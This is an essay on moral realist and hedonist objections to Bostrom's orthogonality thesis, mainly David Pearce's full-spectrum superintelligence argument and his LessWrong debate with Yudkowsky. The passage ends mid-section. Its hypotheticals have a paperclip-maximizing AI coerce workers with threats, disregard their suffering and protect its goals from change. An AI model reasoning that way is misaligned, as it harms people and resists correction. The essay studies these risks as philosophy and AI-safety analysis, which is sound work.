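# Moral Realist and Hedonist Transhumanist Objections to the Orthogonality Thesis

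## The orthogonality thesis and the moral philosophy behind the dispute

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any ultimate goal. The dispute is mostly about whether a superintelligence, a mind far more intelligent than any human, would have to care about suffering. Defenders of the thesis think it might care a great deal or not at all, depending on how it came about. Two overlapping groups of critics think it would have to care. The moral realists among them hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, and they expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to discover which things are and act accordingly. The hedonist transhumanists want to use technology to improve the condition of living things, and they believe all value lies in how experiences feel. They expect a superintelligence to understand what agony feels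 like and to want to end it.

### Bostrom's thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the thesis its standard form. It describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so in principle "more or less any level of intelligence" can be combined with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Money is usually not a final goal, because we value it for what it can buy (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, each point on the graph represents a possible agent.

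The "more or less" in the thesis allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception supports the view that great intelligence brings kindness.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he deliberately chose the word over "rationality". The moral philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain due on a future Tuesday. He would rather face great suffering on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on a Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his argument requires only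 that such a man could be superb at forecasting and planning. So even if a critic is right that a truly rational mind would never be indifferent to suffering, that doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about intelligence.

The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, nicknamed Clippy, an imagined agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It estimates how many paperclips there would be after each action open to it, then takes the action with the highest expected number. It might study chemistry or treat its neighbours politely, as long as this helped it make paperclips. It might also dismantle those neighbours for materials. The dispute is partly about whether it could fully understand what that would be like for them and still do it. Bostrom's other examples are an agent that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates the decimals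 of pi forever. He thinks it would be easier to build a machine with goals like these than one with human values.

The thesis concerns only what is possible and does not predict which goals real machines will have. Bostrom says in a footnote that it also does not make it easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people worried about AI of sliding from this modest claim to a much bolder one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. A critic who argues that intelligent minds *tend* towards compassion is attacking only the bolder claim. To refute Bostrom, a critic has to show that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could not exist, and a single workable design for one would prove the critic wrong.

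### Who was arguing

The best-known hedonist critic is the British philosopher David Pearce. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would abolish suffering in all sentient life, and argued that we ought to bring this about. Three years later he and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, so the two sides of this dispute have common roots. Bostrom (2005) included both the elimination of unnecessary suffering and the possible creation of superintelligent machines in his description of transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology. He and Pearce disagree about whether such machines would also want to eliminate that suffering.

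The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) finds the thesis implicit in a 2008 paper by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Much of the early argument took place around 2012 and 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, posted a draft there, *General purpose intelligence*, written mainly for philosophers. It argued against the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality", and Armstrong said he would count it a success if it forced people with that instinct to produce positive arguments.

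In his post *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, Jonatas Müller combined moral realism about good and bad feelings with the claim that separate selves are an illusion. He is easy to confuse with the philosopher Vincent C. Müller, who also wrote about the thesis in a paper with Michael Cannon. They treat the thesis as one of two premises in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. The other premise is that AI may reach a superintelligent level at which humans lose control.

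### The terms of the argument

Moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives the example of the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise, which appears to report a fact just as "Nyx is a black cat" does. Many realists also hold that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. The objection to orthogonality needs this further claim. If moral facts depended on human attitudes or customs, a machine could learn all about them and have no more reason to act on them than an anthropologist has to observe a taboo she studies.

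Moral cognitivism is the weaker view that moral judgments express beliefs, which can be true or false. If you tell a friend that it was wrong to read your diary, a cognitivist thinks you have stated something you could be mistaken about, while a non-cognitivist thinks you have done something closer to voicing disapproval. Error theorists are cognitivists but not realists, because they think moral claims are meant to state facts but all fail to do so, as claims about unicorns do.

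The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes ethical from psychological hedonism. Ethical hedonism holds that only pleasure has value and only pain or displeasure has disvalue, so a toothache is bad because of how it feels. Psychological hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain motivate us. Jeremy Bentham asserted both in the opening lines of his best-known book. Pearce relies on the ethical claim, since he identifies value with a kind of experience. He treats the psychological claim as a rule of thumb about people, which is prudent because a law of human psychology would not apply to a machine.

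The is–ought gap is David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. For example, a hot stove will burn a child who touches it, but you can conclude that you ought to pull the child away only if you add a moral premise, such as "children's pain is bad".

Hume also held that belief alone does not move us to act. A woman who is certain that an antibiotic will cure her infection may still leave the pills in the drawer if she does not want to be well (an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, 2006). On this view, a desire is contrary to reason only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Hume wrote that someone who avoids both mistakes can prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without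 offending against reason. A well-informed paperclip maximizer also avoids both mistakes. Most philosophers probably still accept Hume's theory, though Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and others think that a moral belief can move a person by itself.

The last pair of terms, motivational internalism and motivational externalism, concerns the connection between moral judgment and motivation. Suppose two people both say that giving to famine relief is a duty, but one donates and the other feels no inclination to. Internalists think that sincerely judging an act right or wrong necessarily brings at least some motivation to act accordingly. They will say that the second person doesn't really mean it, doesn't understand what a duty is, or would be motivated if not for something like depression. Externalists think the second person can mean it and still lack any desire to donate.

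If moral judgments are beliefs, a critic of the orthogonality thesis has two main ways to argue that moral knowledge leads to moral action. The critic can reject Hume's theory that beliefs motivate action only when combined with a desire, or show that every highly intelligent mind already has the right desire. The second option comes close to assuming what the critic set out to prove.

### The objection in four steps

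With these terms in hand, the critics' case looks like this:

1. There are moral facts, among them the fact that suffering is bad.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would come to know them.
3. Knowing them would give it some motivation to act accordingly.
4. That motivation would prevail over its other goals.

If all four claims are true of every possible mind above some level of intelligence, no superintelligence can be a paperclip maximizer, and the orthogonality thesis fails where it matters most. Bostrom and others who defend the thesis can grant any three of the claims. A moral realist, for example, can accept the thesis by holding that moral facts exist but that some minds would fail to recognize them or would not be moved by them.

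Jonatas Müller uses hedonism to fill in the steps of the argument. A commenter called Carl restated his version in five points, and Müller accepted the restatement, asking only that it refer to good and bad feelings, which he thought a broader notion than pleasure and pain. In Carl's restatement, pleasure and pain motivate any brain or algorithm organized around them, and everything else people seem to want is a means of getting pleasure or avoiding pain. A mind that reflects on this will therefore pursue its own pleasure. But if it understands the physical world, it will also see that it has no lasting self to favour, so its egoistic hedonism will become concern for everyone's pleasure and pain.

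The weak spot is the phrase "organized around them" in the opening point. Carl noted that programmers already write software whose preferences concern a model of its surroundings, without anything that works like pleasure or pain. Müller answered that a machine without feelings might infer the value of feelings by observing living things, and that otherwise it would have "no logical reason to act one way or another". But Clippy does not need such a reason, because its rule picks an action regardless. Müller also conceded that human designers might force a superintelligence to act unethically, which he called the gravest existential risk we face. Since the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, he thereby conceded most of what was in dispute.

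Error theorists and non-cognitivists reject the argument's first step. Critics of the orthogonality thesis who accept that step usually base the argument on suffering, because its badness seems to be the moral fact that is hardest to doubt. Müller argues that even if we were living in a simulation and were wrong about the entire outside world, we could still be certain that a bad feeling feels bad.

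Learning moral facts is harder than it sounds. Because of the is–ought gap, a mind could know all of physics without being able to derive a moral conclusion from it. Realists reply that such gaps are common, since no set of non-biological premises entails a biological conclusion either, yet people still do biology. Realists suggest that we learn moral truths as we learn scientific ones, by adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other, or as we learn mathematics. If they are right, more intelligence should help. Lu (2026) similarly argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that if some moral claims are universally true, an AI able to reflect openly on its own moral principles could converge with humans on some of them. But this argument is about AIs that already reflect on morality, and a paperclip maximizer would do that only if it led to more paperclips.

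The LessWrong argument kept returning to the step from knowledge to motivation. One commenter granted for the sake of argument that importance is objective, so that a Clippy could realize that paperclips are unimportant, and observed that everything then depends on whether it could realize this without being motivated by it. Realists who think this is impossible can draw a good analogy with pain. If someone says that an experience will hurt her but has no inclination to avoid it, we suspect that she is insincere or has not understood the word, yet "this will hurt" states a fact. Perhaps "this is wrong" works the same way. The analogy is with pain that the speaker expects to feel herself, so it does not cover a machine that foresees pain only in others. This helps to explain why Müller needed his further claim that the self is unreal.

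Even if moral judgments always motivate, they need not override other motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers, including internalists, uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires produces overriding motivation. The error theorist J. L. Mackie attributed a view of this kind to Plato, whom he read as believing in a Form of the Good so compelling that whoever knows it will pursue it against every contrary inclination. But people sometimes break a promise because they are tired, even though they know they should keep it. Similarly, a machine with a faint reluctance to cause pain and a much stronger desire to make paperclips would go on making paperclips. It would also have a reason to stop that reluctance from growing, because, as Bostrom points out, an agent is generally more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has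 them later.

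## David Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

Full-spectrum superintelligence is David Pearce's name for a mind that has mastered both the formal and the felt properties of minds. The formal properties are those an equation or program could describe, such as which neurons fire when a child burns her hand. The felt properties are what experiences are like, such as how the burn feels to the child. A caption in Pearce (2020), *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, describes this combination as "Turing plus Shulgin". Alan Turing laid the foundations of computer science, and Alexander Shulgin was a chemist who made psychedelic drugs and tried them on himself.

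Pearce (2012) proposed full-spectrum superintelligence in *The Biointelligence Explosion* as a rival to the usual picture of a superintelligent machine. He expected our own descendants to become superintelligent by editing their genes and adding chips to their brains, with ordinary AI as a tool. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, in a commentary published with Pearce's chapter, doubted that this would go smoothly. Roboticists in the 1980s had tried to reach human-level intelligence by stacking one layer of behaviour on another, and each new layer caused errors in the ones below. Nourbakhsh expected people who edit their own genomes to spend their time dealing with similar side effects. His doubt does not affect the orthogonality thesis, which concerns whether such a mind would have to be kind if it ever existed.

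### The six criteria

Pearce calls his list of criteria provisional and incomplete. On his account, a full-spectrum superintelligence has:

1. Phenomenal binding and a running simulation of the world. The mind joins features that its parts process separately, such as colour, edges and motion, into whole objects in a single scene. Some people with brain damage partly lose this ability. Those with akinetopsia cannot see motion, and those with simultanagnosia can take in only one object at a time.
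2. A unitary self, at least from moment to moment. Without one, Pearce thinks, nobody is there to be intelligent. He regards a personal computer as a collection of algorithms with an operating system.
3. Perspective-taking, which includes keeping track of nested states of mind ("he believes that she hopes that they fear"). Pearce gives this skill much of the credit for our species' success.
4. A measure of what matters. Some prodigies can name the weekday of any date, while Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics. Pearce thinks that intelligence includes knowing which achievement is more important, though he admits that people disagree greatly about what matters.
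5. Competence across states of consciousness, such as dreams, drug experiences and whatever a bat experiences when it echolocates. The mind can reason and pursue goals in all of them.
6. The formal reasoning that IQ tests score. Pearce thinks science and advanced technology are impossible without it, but that it isn't enough by itself.

Faster computers clearly help with formal reasoning, but Pearce finds it much less clear that they help with the other abilities that make up full-spectrum intelligence. He uses binding and the unitary self mainly to argue that digital computers cannot be conscious. His case for benevolence depends more on perspective-taking and the measure of what matters.

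### From feeling pain to not causing it

Pearce begins with the obvious objection that benevolence looks like a mere personality trait and that nothing seems incoherent about a malevolent God. Some sociopaths score high on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care.

Pearce replies that sociopaths know less than they seem to. He argues that intelligence includes representing the world accurately, which is a matter of degree, and that the world includes minds with subjective experiences. He considers what it is like to be you as much a fact of nature as the mass of an electron, so a mind that knew nothing of such first-person facts would be as ignorant as one that had never grasped the second law of thermodynamics.

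Pearce illustrates this kind of ignorance with a story about a tribe of people blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences and becomes convinced they are important. Any sighted person knows he is right, but he has no words that would show this to the others, and he sounds psychotic to them. They are missing something real, however well they reason.

The argument depends mostly on its next step, from knowing about agony to feeling it. Mutations in the SCN9A gene can leave a person unable to feel pain. A doctor with such a mutation could learn which nerves carry pain signals and how much morphine a patient needs. But on Pearce's view, she would have to feel her patients' pain to represent it well.

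His model for this is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel touch or pain that they see in others. Pearce writes that someone with the condition who sees you cut yourself may feel a stab as sharp as yours, and that signs of your pleasure give them joy. The slides for his talk *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* quote a synaesthete called Alice, who has never understood how people can enjoy bloodthirsty films, because she feels the injuries she sees. Pearce imagines a superintelligence with a much more general version of Alice's condition, which would let it share the experience of every mind it could reach.

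Pearce concludes that such a mind could not wantonly hurt you, because it would feel your pain as its own. Human synaesthetes may still do harm because they are not intelligent enough to work out what would be best for everyone, but a superintelligence would be. Pearce also thinks this overcomes the is–ought gap. If your hand is in a fire, you pull it out without first deriving an "ought" from an "is", because the pain already includes the demand that it stop. He suggests that a full-spectrum superintelligence might do something similar for all the suffering within its reach.

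However, a mind that feels your pain has a reason to stop feeling it, and helping you is only one way to do that. Just as Alice can turn off the film, a superintelligence could stop attending to people in pain or remove its own capacity to feel what they feel. Pearce can correctly say that it would then no longer be full-spectrum, but it might be just as good at making paperclips.

Pearce's argument also requires the superintelligence to be feeling the pain now. Someone who has had a kidney stone knows what it is like, yet she can discuss a friend's kidney stone without feeling any pain. If remembering pain is enough to understand it, a superintelligence could feel agony once, remember exactly what it was like, and go on causing it in others.

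The word "wantonly" leaves another gap in Pearce's argument. A paperclip maximizer doesn't hurt people wantonly, because it hurts them for a purpose. Pearce says that a full-spectrum superintelligence could not hurt you "whether by neglect or design", so he must mean to rule out purposeful harm too. This requires the shared pain to outweigh every other goal the mind might have, and he doesn't show that it would.

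### Callousness and cruelty

According to Pearce, a sociopath knows that a victim is in pain in roughly the way that a blind physicist knows that grass is green. He thinks the rest of us are only somewhat better, because natural selection favoured creatures that treat their own lives as the centre of the world. He suggests that by posthuman standards we may all be "quasi-sociopaths", and he regards this as an intellectual failure as well as a moral one.

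Pearce rejects the objection that empathy is just agreeableness and has little to do with intellect. He argues that reading minds is hard intellectual work, sometimes involving five or six layers of "I think that you hope that she believes". That is true, but he also warns that partial and selective empathy makes for better interrogators and torturers. Following layers of belief and hope is a different skill from feeling what someone else feels. A con artist can be very good at following those layers, and only the shared feeling is supposed to stop anyone from being cruel.

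The case of sadists needs a separate answer, because they seem to take a keen interest in how their victims feel. One critic told Pearce about burning ants to death with a magnifying glass, knowing that they suffered and enjoying it partly for that reason. Pearce replied that the critic had an inaccurate picture of what was happening to the ants. Watching them squirm presumably released opioids in the critic's brain, and the resulting pleasure made their panic seem enjoyable, which panic is not for whoever is panicking. Pearce compared this to stimulating a part of the brain that makes everything seem funny. A parent in that state might laugh while their child drowned, even though the drowning would not be funny.

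However, the critic never thought the ants were having fun. A sadist enjoys his victim's pain because he believes it is horrible for the victim, and he might well lose interest if he learned that the victim was acting. His pleasure is a response to the pain and need not be part of his beliefs about it. If it were an error to feel something the victim doesn't, a nurse's tenderness towards a frightened patient would also be an error, since the patient feels fear, not tenderness.

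To avoid this, Pearce would have to say that an accurate representation of panic consists of panic and excludes any other feeling about it. That claim is even stronger than the claim that representing agony means feeling it, so he can't use the argument about sadists to support the weaker claim. The argument also doesn't apply to Clippy, which takes no pleasure in anyone's pain.

The critic also said they would refuse to have their brain rewired to feel empathy for ants. Pearce compared this to a very empathetic person refusing to learn quantum physics, who would still be ignorant even if by choice. This is a fair reply about what the critic knows, but it gives them no reason to accept the rewiring.

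### What Pearce does not claim

Pearce expects a superintelligence to be friendly to all sentient beings, but he does not promise that it would be good for humans. He says that a God-like mind would no more favour humans than it would favour "Aryans", and he finds it unclear why a benevolent one would want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on walking the Earth. He points out that a factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler who cannot yet talk, and he asks whether an empathetic superintelligence would view us any more indulgently than we view people who murder children. It might rebuild a person as a "blissful smart angel", or it might convert everything within reach into utilitronium, matter arranged to hold as much pleasure as possible, which would eliminate every existing form of life.

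Pearce makes a larger concession about machines without conscious experience, which he calls zombies. He accepts that someone might program a zombie to turn the world into utilitronium, or into dolorium, matter arranged to hold as much suffering as possible. The zombie would have no insight into the significance of what it was doing. Pearce doubts that zombies could outwit people, but he thinks it is probably safest to be agnostic about how well they will ever read minds.

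Pearce also believes that all digital computers are zombies. His slides *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence* put large language models such as ChatGPT in this category, and describe full-spectrum superintelligence as the sum of zombie superintelligence, neurochips and genetically rewritten biological minds.

This makes his objection much narrower than it first looks. Anyone who hears that superintelligence entails benevolence will probably think of AI, but Pearce offers no reassurance about AI that runs on digital computers. If someone could program a zombie to turn the world into dolorium, someone could program one to turn it into paperclips, and one such design is enough for Bostrom's argument. Pearce can still reject the orthogonality thesis by refusing to call the machine superintelligent, and he prefers words like "savantism" and "malware", but the machine would be just as dangerous whatever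 it was called.

Pearce traces the thesis to the view that value judgments are neither true nor false, a view he attributes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organization Yudkowsky co-founded. But his own position suggests that the thesis doesn't depend on that view, since he thinks suffering is objectively bad and still allows for a powerful machine whose only goal is to produce it.

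### Whether the definition already includes caring

Pearce may be describing intelligence, or he may be defining it to include kindness. He says that "intelligence" is a folk concept and that any definition of it is a stipulation. In an interview excerpted in Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016), he says that a superintelligence is "by definition" not ignorant.

The Qualia Computing post is by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, a consciousness researcher who shares much of Pearce's outlook and had put the question to him. Gómez-Emilsson thinks the dispute is largely about which concept of intelligence people start from. He accepts that a superintelligence could know nothing about anyone's experience if intelligence is only the ability to optimize a given utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. It could take over the world "and never suspect that anyone actually lived in it",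 because it could predict people well enough from their past behaviour. He calls this concept of intelligence "fair enough" for work on AI safety, and objects only when people treat it as all that intelligence is or ever will be.

Pearce's definition reasonably counts a mind as ignorant if it has no idea how anything feels, and a mind could have that knowledge without being kind. The requirement to care comes from the definition's measure of what matters, which Pearce says nature supplies in the form of the pleasure-pain axis. He says that anyone who thinks your agony doesn't matter has not adequately represented it. By this definition, a mind that ranks paperclips above agony fails a test of intelligence, however much it knows.

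Pearce also writes as if understanding every perspective meant weighing them all impartially. But a general could know exactly how much both armies will suffer and still count only the losses on his own side, which may be wicked but involves no factual error.

If Pearce dropped both the measure of what matters and the impartial weighing, he could still claim that agony moves whoever feels it. That isn't true by definition, and it is plausible about severe pain. But then the motivation comes from feeling the pain, so a mind that could represent pain without feeling it could avoid being moved. Most representations lack the properties of what they represent. A computer model of a hurricane, for example, isn't wet. Pearce can answer that pain is a special case, because what has to be represented is how it feels. He is probably right that nobody fully knows what agony is like without having felt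 something similar. But the person in the kidney stone example meets that requirement and is no longer in pain.

Pearce acknowledges that intelligence commonly means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is close to Bostrom's definition, under which a paperclip maximizer needs to feel our pain only if that helps it make paperclips. Pearce thinks a machine without feelings would be at a disadvantage, because predicting people from their atoms alone would take longer than the age of the universe. But he admits that cruder methods often work, since you don't need a theory of mind to predict that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today. Yudkowsky replied to Pearce that a machine could predict suffering arbitrarily well without being moved by it.

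### Worley's objection

In 2019 Gómez-Emilsson's blog reprinted the central part of the essay as Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, and a reader, G. Gordon Worley III, objected in the comments. Worley said the argument assumes that a superintelligence would understand other minds as humans do, by reusing the machinery with which it understands itself. If I imagine your toothache using the same machinery that registers my own, I may feel some of the pain. But a superintelligence might use one system for its own states and a separate one to predict everyone else's. Worley saw no reason to expect empathy from such a mind, and thought the whole argument fails without it.

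This is a strong objection. Mirror-touch synaesthesia seems to be an extreme form of the human design. It may indicate how very strong empathy would affect a mind built like ours, but it can't show that accurately modelling pain always requires feeling it.

Gómez-Emilsson replied by distinguishing causal power from full-spectrum intelligence. He agreed that a zombie AI could take over the world, in the sense of deciding what the whole reachable future looks like, but said it could not investigate the many kinds of experience that evolution has never used. A full-spectrum mind must understand every subjective point of view at least as well as we do. It would also see through the ordinary belief in a lasting, separate self, so "if it is rational" it would aim at the well-being of all sentient beings. He said he only wanted to explain what a broader conception of intelligence involves, and that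 none of this was a reason to stop worrying about AI without feelings.

Gómez-Emilsson's reply does not answer Worley's point about design. He defends the claim that full-spectrum minds are kind by requiring them to understand every point of view, but he gives up any claim that powerful minds are kind. He also concedes more than Pearce did. The dangerous optimizers in Pearce's essay are zombies, whereas Gómez-Emilsson allows for a powerful, partly conscious superintelligence that uses new kinds of experience for its own purposes.

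## Whether a machine can predict suffering without being moved by it

Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this question on LessWrong in 2013, in the comments under *Decision Theory FAQ*, a post on theories of rational choice. Yudkowsky had read Pearce at sixteen and once shared his outlook, but by then he thought a paperclip maximizer could know everything useful about suffering and go on making paperclips. Pearce thought the maximizer would change its goal once it found out what suffering is like.

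Pearce claimed that an ideally rational agent satisfies the stronger of two preferences, whether it belongs to a woman who wants a burger or to the cow that would be killed for it. Yudkowsky replied that this requires "some stage at which a fact grabs control of a mind" and changes what it does, regardless of how the mind is built. The rest of the exchange was mostly about whether any fact could do that.

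### Two kinds of paperclip maximizer

Pearce first imagined a human paperclip maximizer. With conditioning, indoctrination and electrodes in the brain's reward centres, an experimenter might produce someone who finds paperclips sublime. Pearce thought this person could be cured. Paperclips seem valuable to him only because of signals from his pleasure and pain centres, so they would stop seeming valuable if a surgeon cut those connections. If he were intelligent, he would learn enough neuroscience to realize this. Pearce thought agony was different because its badness doesn't depend on a link to anything outside the experience.

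Yudkowsky answered that he meant a different design. His maximizer predicts the outcome of each action, counts the expected paperclips and takes the action that yields the most. It uses the same procedure to decide whether to rewrite its own program. It has no feelings about paperclips that neuroscience could explain away.

Suppose Clippy can use either threats or kindness to get factory workers to make paperclips. Threats have a 0.9 chance of producing 1,000 paperclips and otherwise produce none, and they cause 100 units of suffering whether or not they work. Kindness produces 850 paperclips for certain and causes no suffering. The expected number from threats is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, which is more than 850, so Clippy chooses threats.

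Suppose the machine also gives suffering a weight, *w*, the number of paperclips it would give up to prevent one unit of suffering. Threats then score 900 − 100*w*, while kindness still scores 850, so the machine chooses threats if *w* is below 0.5 and kindness if it is above. Clippy's *w* is zero, so it chooses threats.

Clippy could discover that the threats will cause 1,000 units of suffering instead of 100, and predict which workers will have nightmares and for how many years. With *w* at zero, threats would still score 900. Better knowledge can change Clippy's choice if it changes the expected number of paperclips. If Clippy learns that frightened workers often sabotage the machines, so that threats have only a 0.8 chance of success, their score falls to 800 and Clippy will be kind. But it would go back to threats if it found a way to prevent the sabotage.

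In these terms, Pearce claims that a mind with accurate knowledge of suffering can't have a *w* of zero. He also needs *w* to be large enough to affect what the machine does. With a *w* of 0.1, the machine would not protect the workers from 100 units of suffering, but it would protect them from 1,000.

### What a critic has to deny

Yudkowsky argued that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis has to deny that a superintelligence could know how many paperclips an action would produce, which plans would produce unusually many, and which possible minds would be good at predicting paperclip counts and finding such plans. If it can know all this, someone can connect its answers to a machine that carries out the best plan.

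He later developed the point in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a long article on a website explaining ideas about AI alignment. If powerful aliens offered us a galaxy's worth of resources for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and we would remember to eat and do useful scientific research along the way. A machine could reason the same way without being offered anything. It would not need a mistaken theory of ethics, because "how many paperclips would this produce?" is a question of fact. Clippy never considers the value of human life when it takes someone apart for materials, so it isn't disagreeing with us about it.

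There are also mathematical descriptions of such agents. Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* uses AIXI, an idealized agent too demanding to build, to argue that superintelligent agents could have essentially arbitrary goals, and then argues that physically possible agents could too. According to Arbital, by early 2017 researchers had also described agents that can reason about themselves and keep their goals when they rewrite their own programs, although these agents needed impractical amounts of computing time. The descriptions leave the choice of goal open. A critic could still say that only agents with kind goals can be made efficient enough to run, but would need a separate argument for that claim.

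One commenter argued roughly, on Pearce's behalf, that Clippy can't tell in advance which knowledge will be useful, so it will have to investigate everything, including what experiences are like. Along the way it might lose interest in paperclips, just as someone who studies theology to defend Christianity might end up an unbeliever.

The usual reply is that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. Clippy would likewise refuse any change that would lead it to make fewer paperclips. The commenter answered that Gandhi knows what the pill does, but Clippy can't know what it will learn before it learns it.

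The objection is fair for minds whose goals depend on their beliefs. The theology student was a Christian because she believed certain things, so evidence could change her mind. But Clippy's pursuit of paperclips doesn't depend on a belief that they are good. New information changes its predictions, but its procedure doesn't let those predictions change the rule it uses to choose between actions. A badly designed Clippy might change its goal by accident, but it would have no particular reason to become compassionate. According to Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some goals would remain stable in powerful machines, and that goals friendly to humans might be among the unstable ones.

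### What Clippy would learn from agony

Pearce accepted that Yudkowsky was describing a machine without experiences. But he had also understood Yudkowsky to say that the machine could grasp what experiences are like. Pearce thought that if an unconscious machine somehow stumbled on consciousness, it would have made one of the most important discoveries possible. He asked how it could learn about agony or bliss without changing its goal. He thought that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it".

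Pearce compared Clippy to an inventor trying to build a perpetual motion machine. An inventor who grasped the second law of thermodynamics would stop, and he thought a Clippy that grasped agony would stop too. But the inventor would stop because the second law shows that his machine won't work, and nothing about agony shows that Clippy's factory won't make paperclips. Clippy would have to acquire a new aim, whereas the inventor only has to learn that he can't achieve the one he already has.

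In his reply, Yudkowsky tried to explain why happiness seems as if it must attract any mind that knows about it. On his account, part of the feeling of happiness is an instruction in the brain to seek more of it. We can't detect this instruction by introspection, so the attraction seems to belong to happiness itself. When we imagine another mind coming to know happiness, we use our own brains, so the imagined mind seems to be attracted too.

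Clippy could model all of this without having any circuits that carry out the instruction. It could predict how strongly Pearce wants to be happy, and even that he would write papers about how hard happiness is to describe. Yudkowsky thought Clippy would then have nothing left to find out. In his view, knowing something means being able to rule out ways the world might have been, and Clippy would have ruled out as many as anyone.

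Many philosophers would reject this account of feelings, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on all of it. He added that someone who can't explain why happiness is so compelling shouldn't be confident that it would compel every mind. Pearce had written that pleasure and pain have value built into them "for reasons we simply don't understand". He may be right, but that is a weak basis for a claim about every possible superintelligence.

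### The symmetry reply

Another participant answered Pearce with a parody, saying that anyone who doesn't want to maximize paperclips simply hasn't understood their appeal. Yudkowsky turned the same idea into a serious argument about a conscious paperclip maximizer that feels paperclips to be wonderful and is driven by that feeling to make more. If fully understanding a mind means being moved by whatever moves it, we can't fully understand this one without wanting to make paperclips ourselves. Most of us would say that we could fully understand it and still not want to. If so, the maximizer could also understand our pain without wanting to stop it.

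Pearce replied that he had seen no evidence that such a feeling could exist. He knew of only one scale on which experiences are good or bad in themselves, the pleasure-pain axis, and he asked how anything could matter without it. The human paperclip fetishist feels ordinary pleasure that has become attached to paperclips. If we shared the fetishist's experience, we would learn that pleasure is good, which we already knew, and we could get the pleasure without the paperclips.

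This is a good answer if pleasure and pain are the only experiences that could have value in themselves. But Pearce also thinks there are utterly alien kinds of experience that we haven't discovered. He can't rule out a second scale of value among them, so he can't be sure what every possible mind would do. When he tried to imagine a mind with both scales, he asked how it would choose between them and admitted that he was "floundering". A commenter suggested that the choice would depend on how much weight the mind gave each scale. If it cared about paperclips a million times more than about pleasure, pain would hardly affect its behaviour.

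The symmetry reply is useful mainly against the idea that understanding a motive always means sharing it. It doesn't refute someone who thinks this is true only of pain. The original Clippy also doesn't need a second scale of value, since in the factory example it prefers 900 to 850 without feeling anything about either number.

### If the model itself suffers

A commenter called Kawoomba objected that Clippy might have to run detailed simulations of people to predict them very accurately. Yudkowsky denies that a physical duplicate of a person could lack experiences, so Kawoomba argued that he should also accept that a simulation with the same functional organization as a person in pain would be in pain. We say that a person is in pain even though only part of their brain produces the pain. By the same reasoning, Clippy would be in pain when it ran such a simulation, and Yudkowsky could no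 longer describe it as a machine that understands suffering without experiencing it.

Yudkowsky replied that a model can give the right answers without copying the process it predicts. He gave the example of Goodstein sequences, which consist of whole numbers and can grow enormously large. A theorem shows that they always end at zero, so you can say where one ends without calculating any of the steps. Similarly, Clippy might be able to predict that a worker will give in to a threat without reproducing the worker's fear.

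But he thought it quite likely that some of Clippy's models would feel pain. Clippy has no reason to avoid making such models, whereas the designer of a friendly AI would want to avoid making them.

Suppose Clippy arrives at its 0.9 by simulating a thousand frightened workers, all of whom really suffer. Threats work nine times out of ten in the simulations, Clippy multiplies 0.9 by 1,000, and threats are still the best option. Another commenter pointed out that the suffering would make no difference unless the simulated workers had some access to Clippy's planning or the controls for its actions. Kawoomba had already granted that their feelings need not guide what Clippy does, but thought that Clippy would still be in pain.

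I would not want to be one of those simulated workers.

Whether Clippy itself is in pain or only part of it is doesn't matter much here. When a person burns her hand, the pain reaches the parts of the brain that control her arm. A programmer could build Clippy without any such connection between pain and action. Pearce can reply that a mind doesn't really understand a pain that can't affect what it does, and that to understand the pain it would have to feel it as its own. But the simulations would still give Clippy accurate predictions, which are all it needs from them.

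### Bensinger's two questions

Rob Bensinger, commenting as RobbBB, separated two questions that Pearce and Yudkowsky had been discussing together. He doubted that consciousness in Pearce's sense exists, but he wanted to find the most defensible version of Pearce's view.

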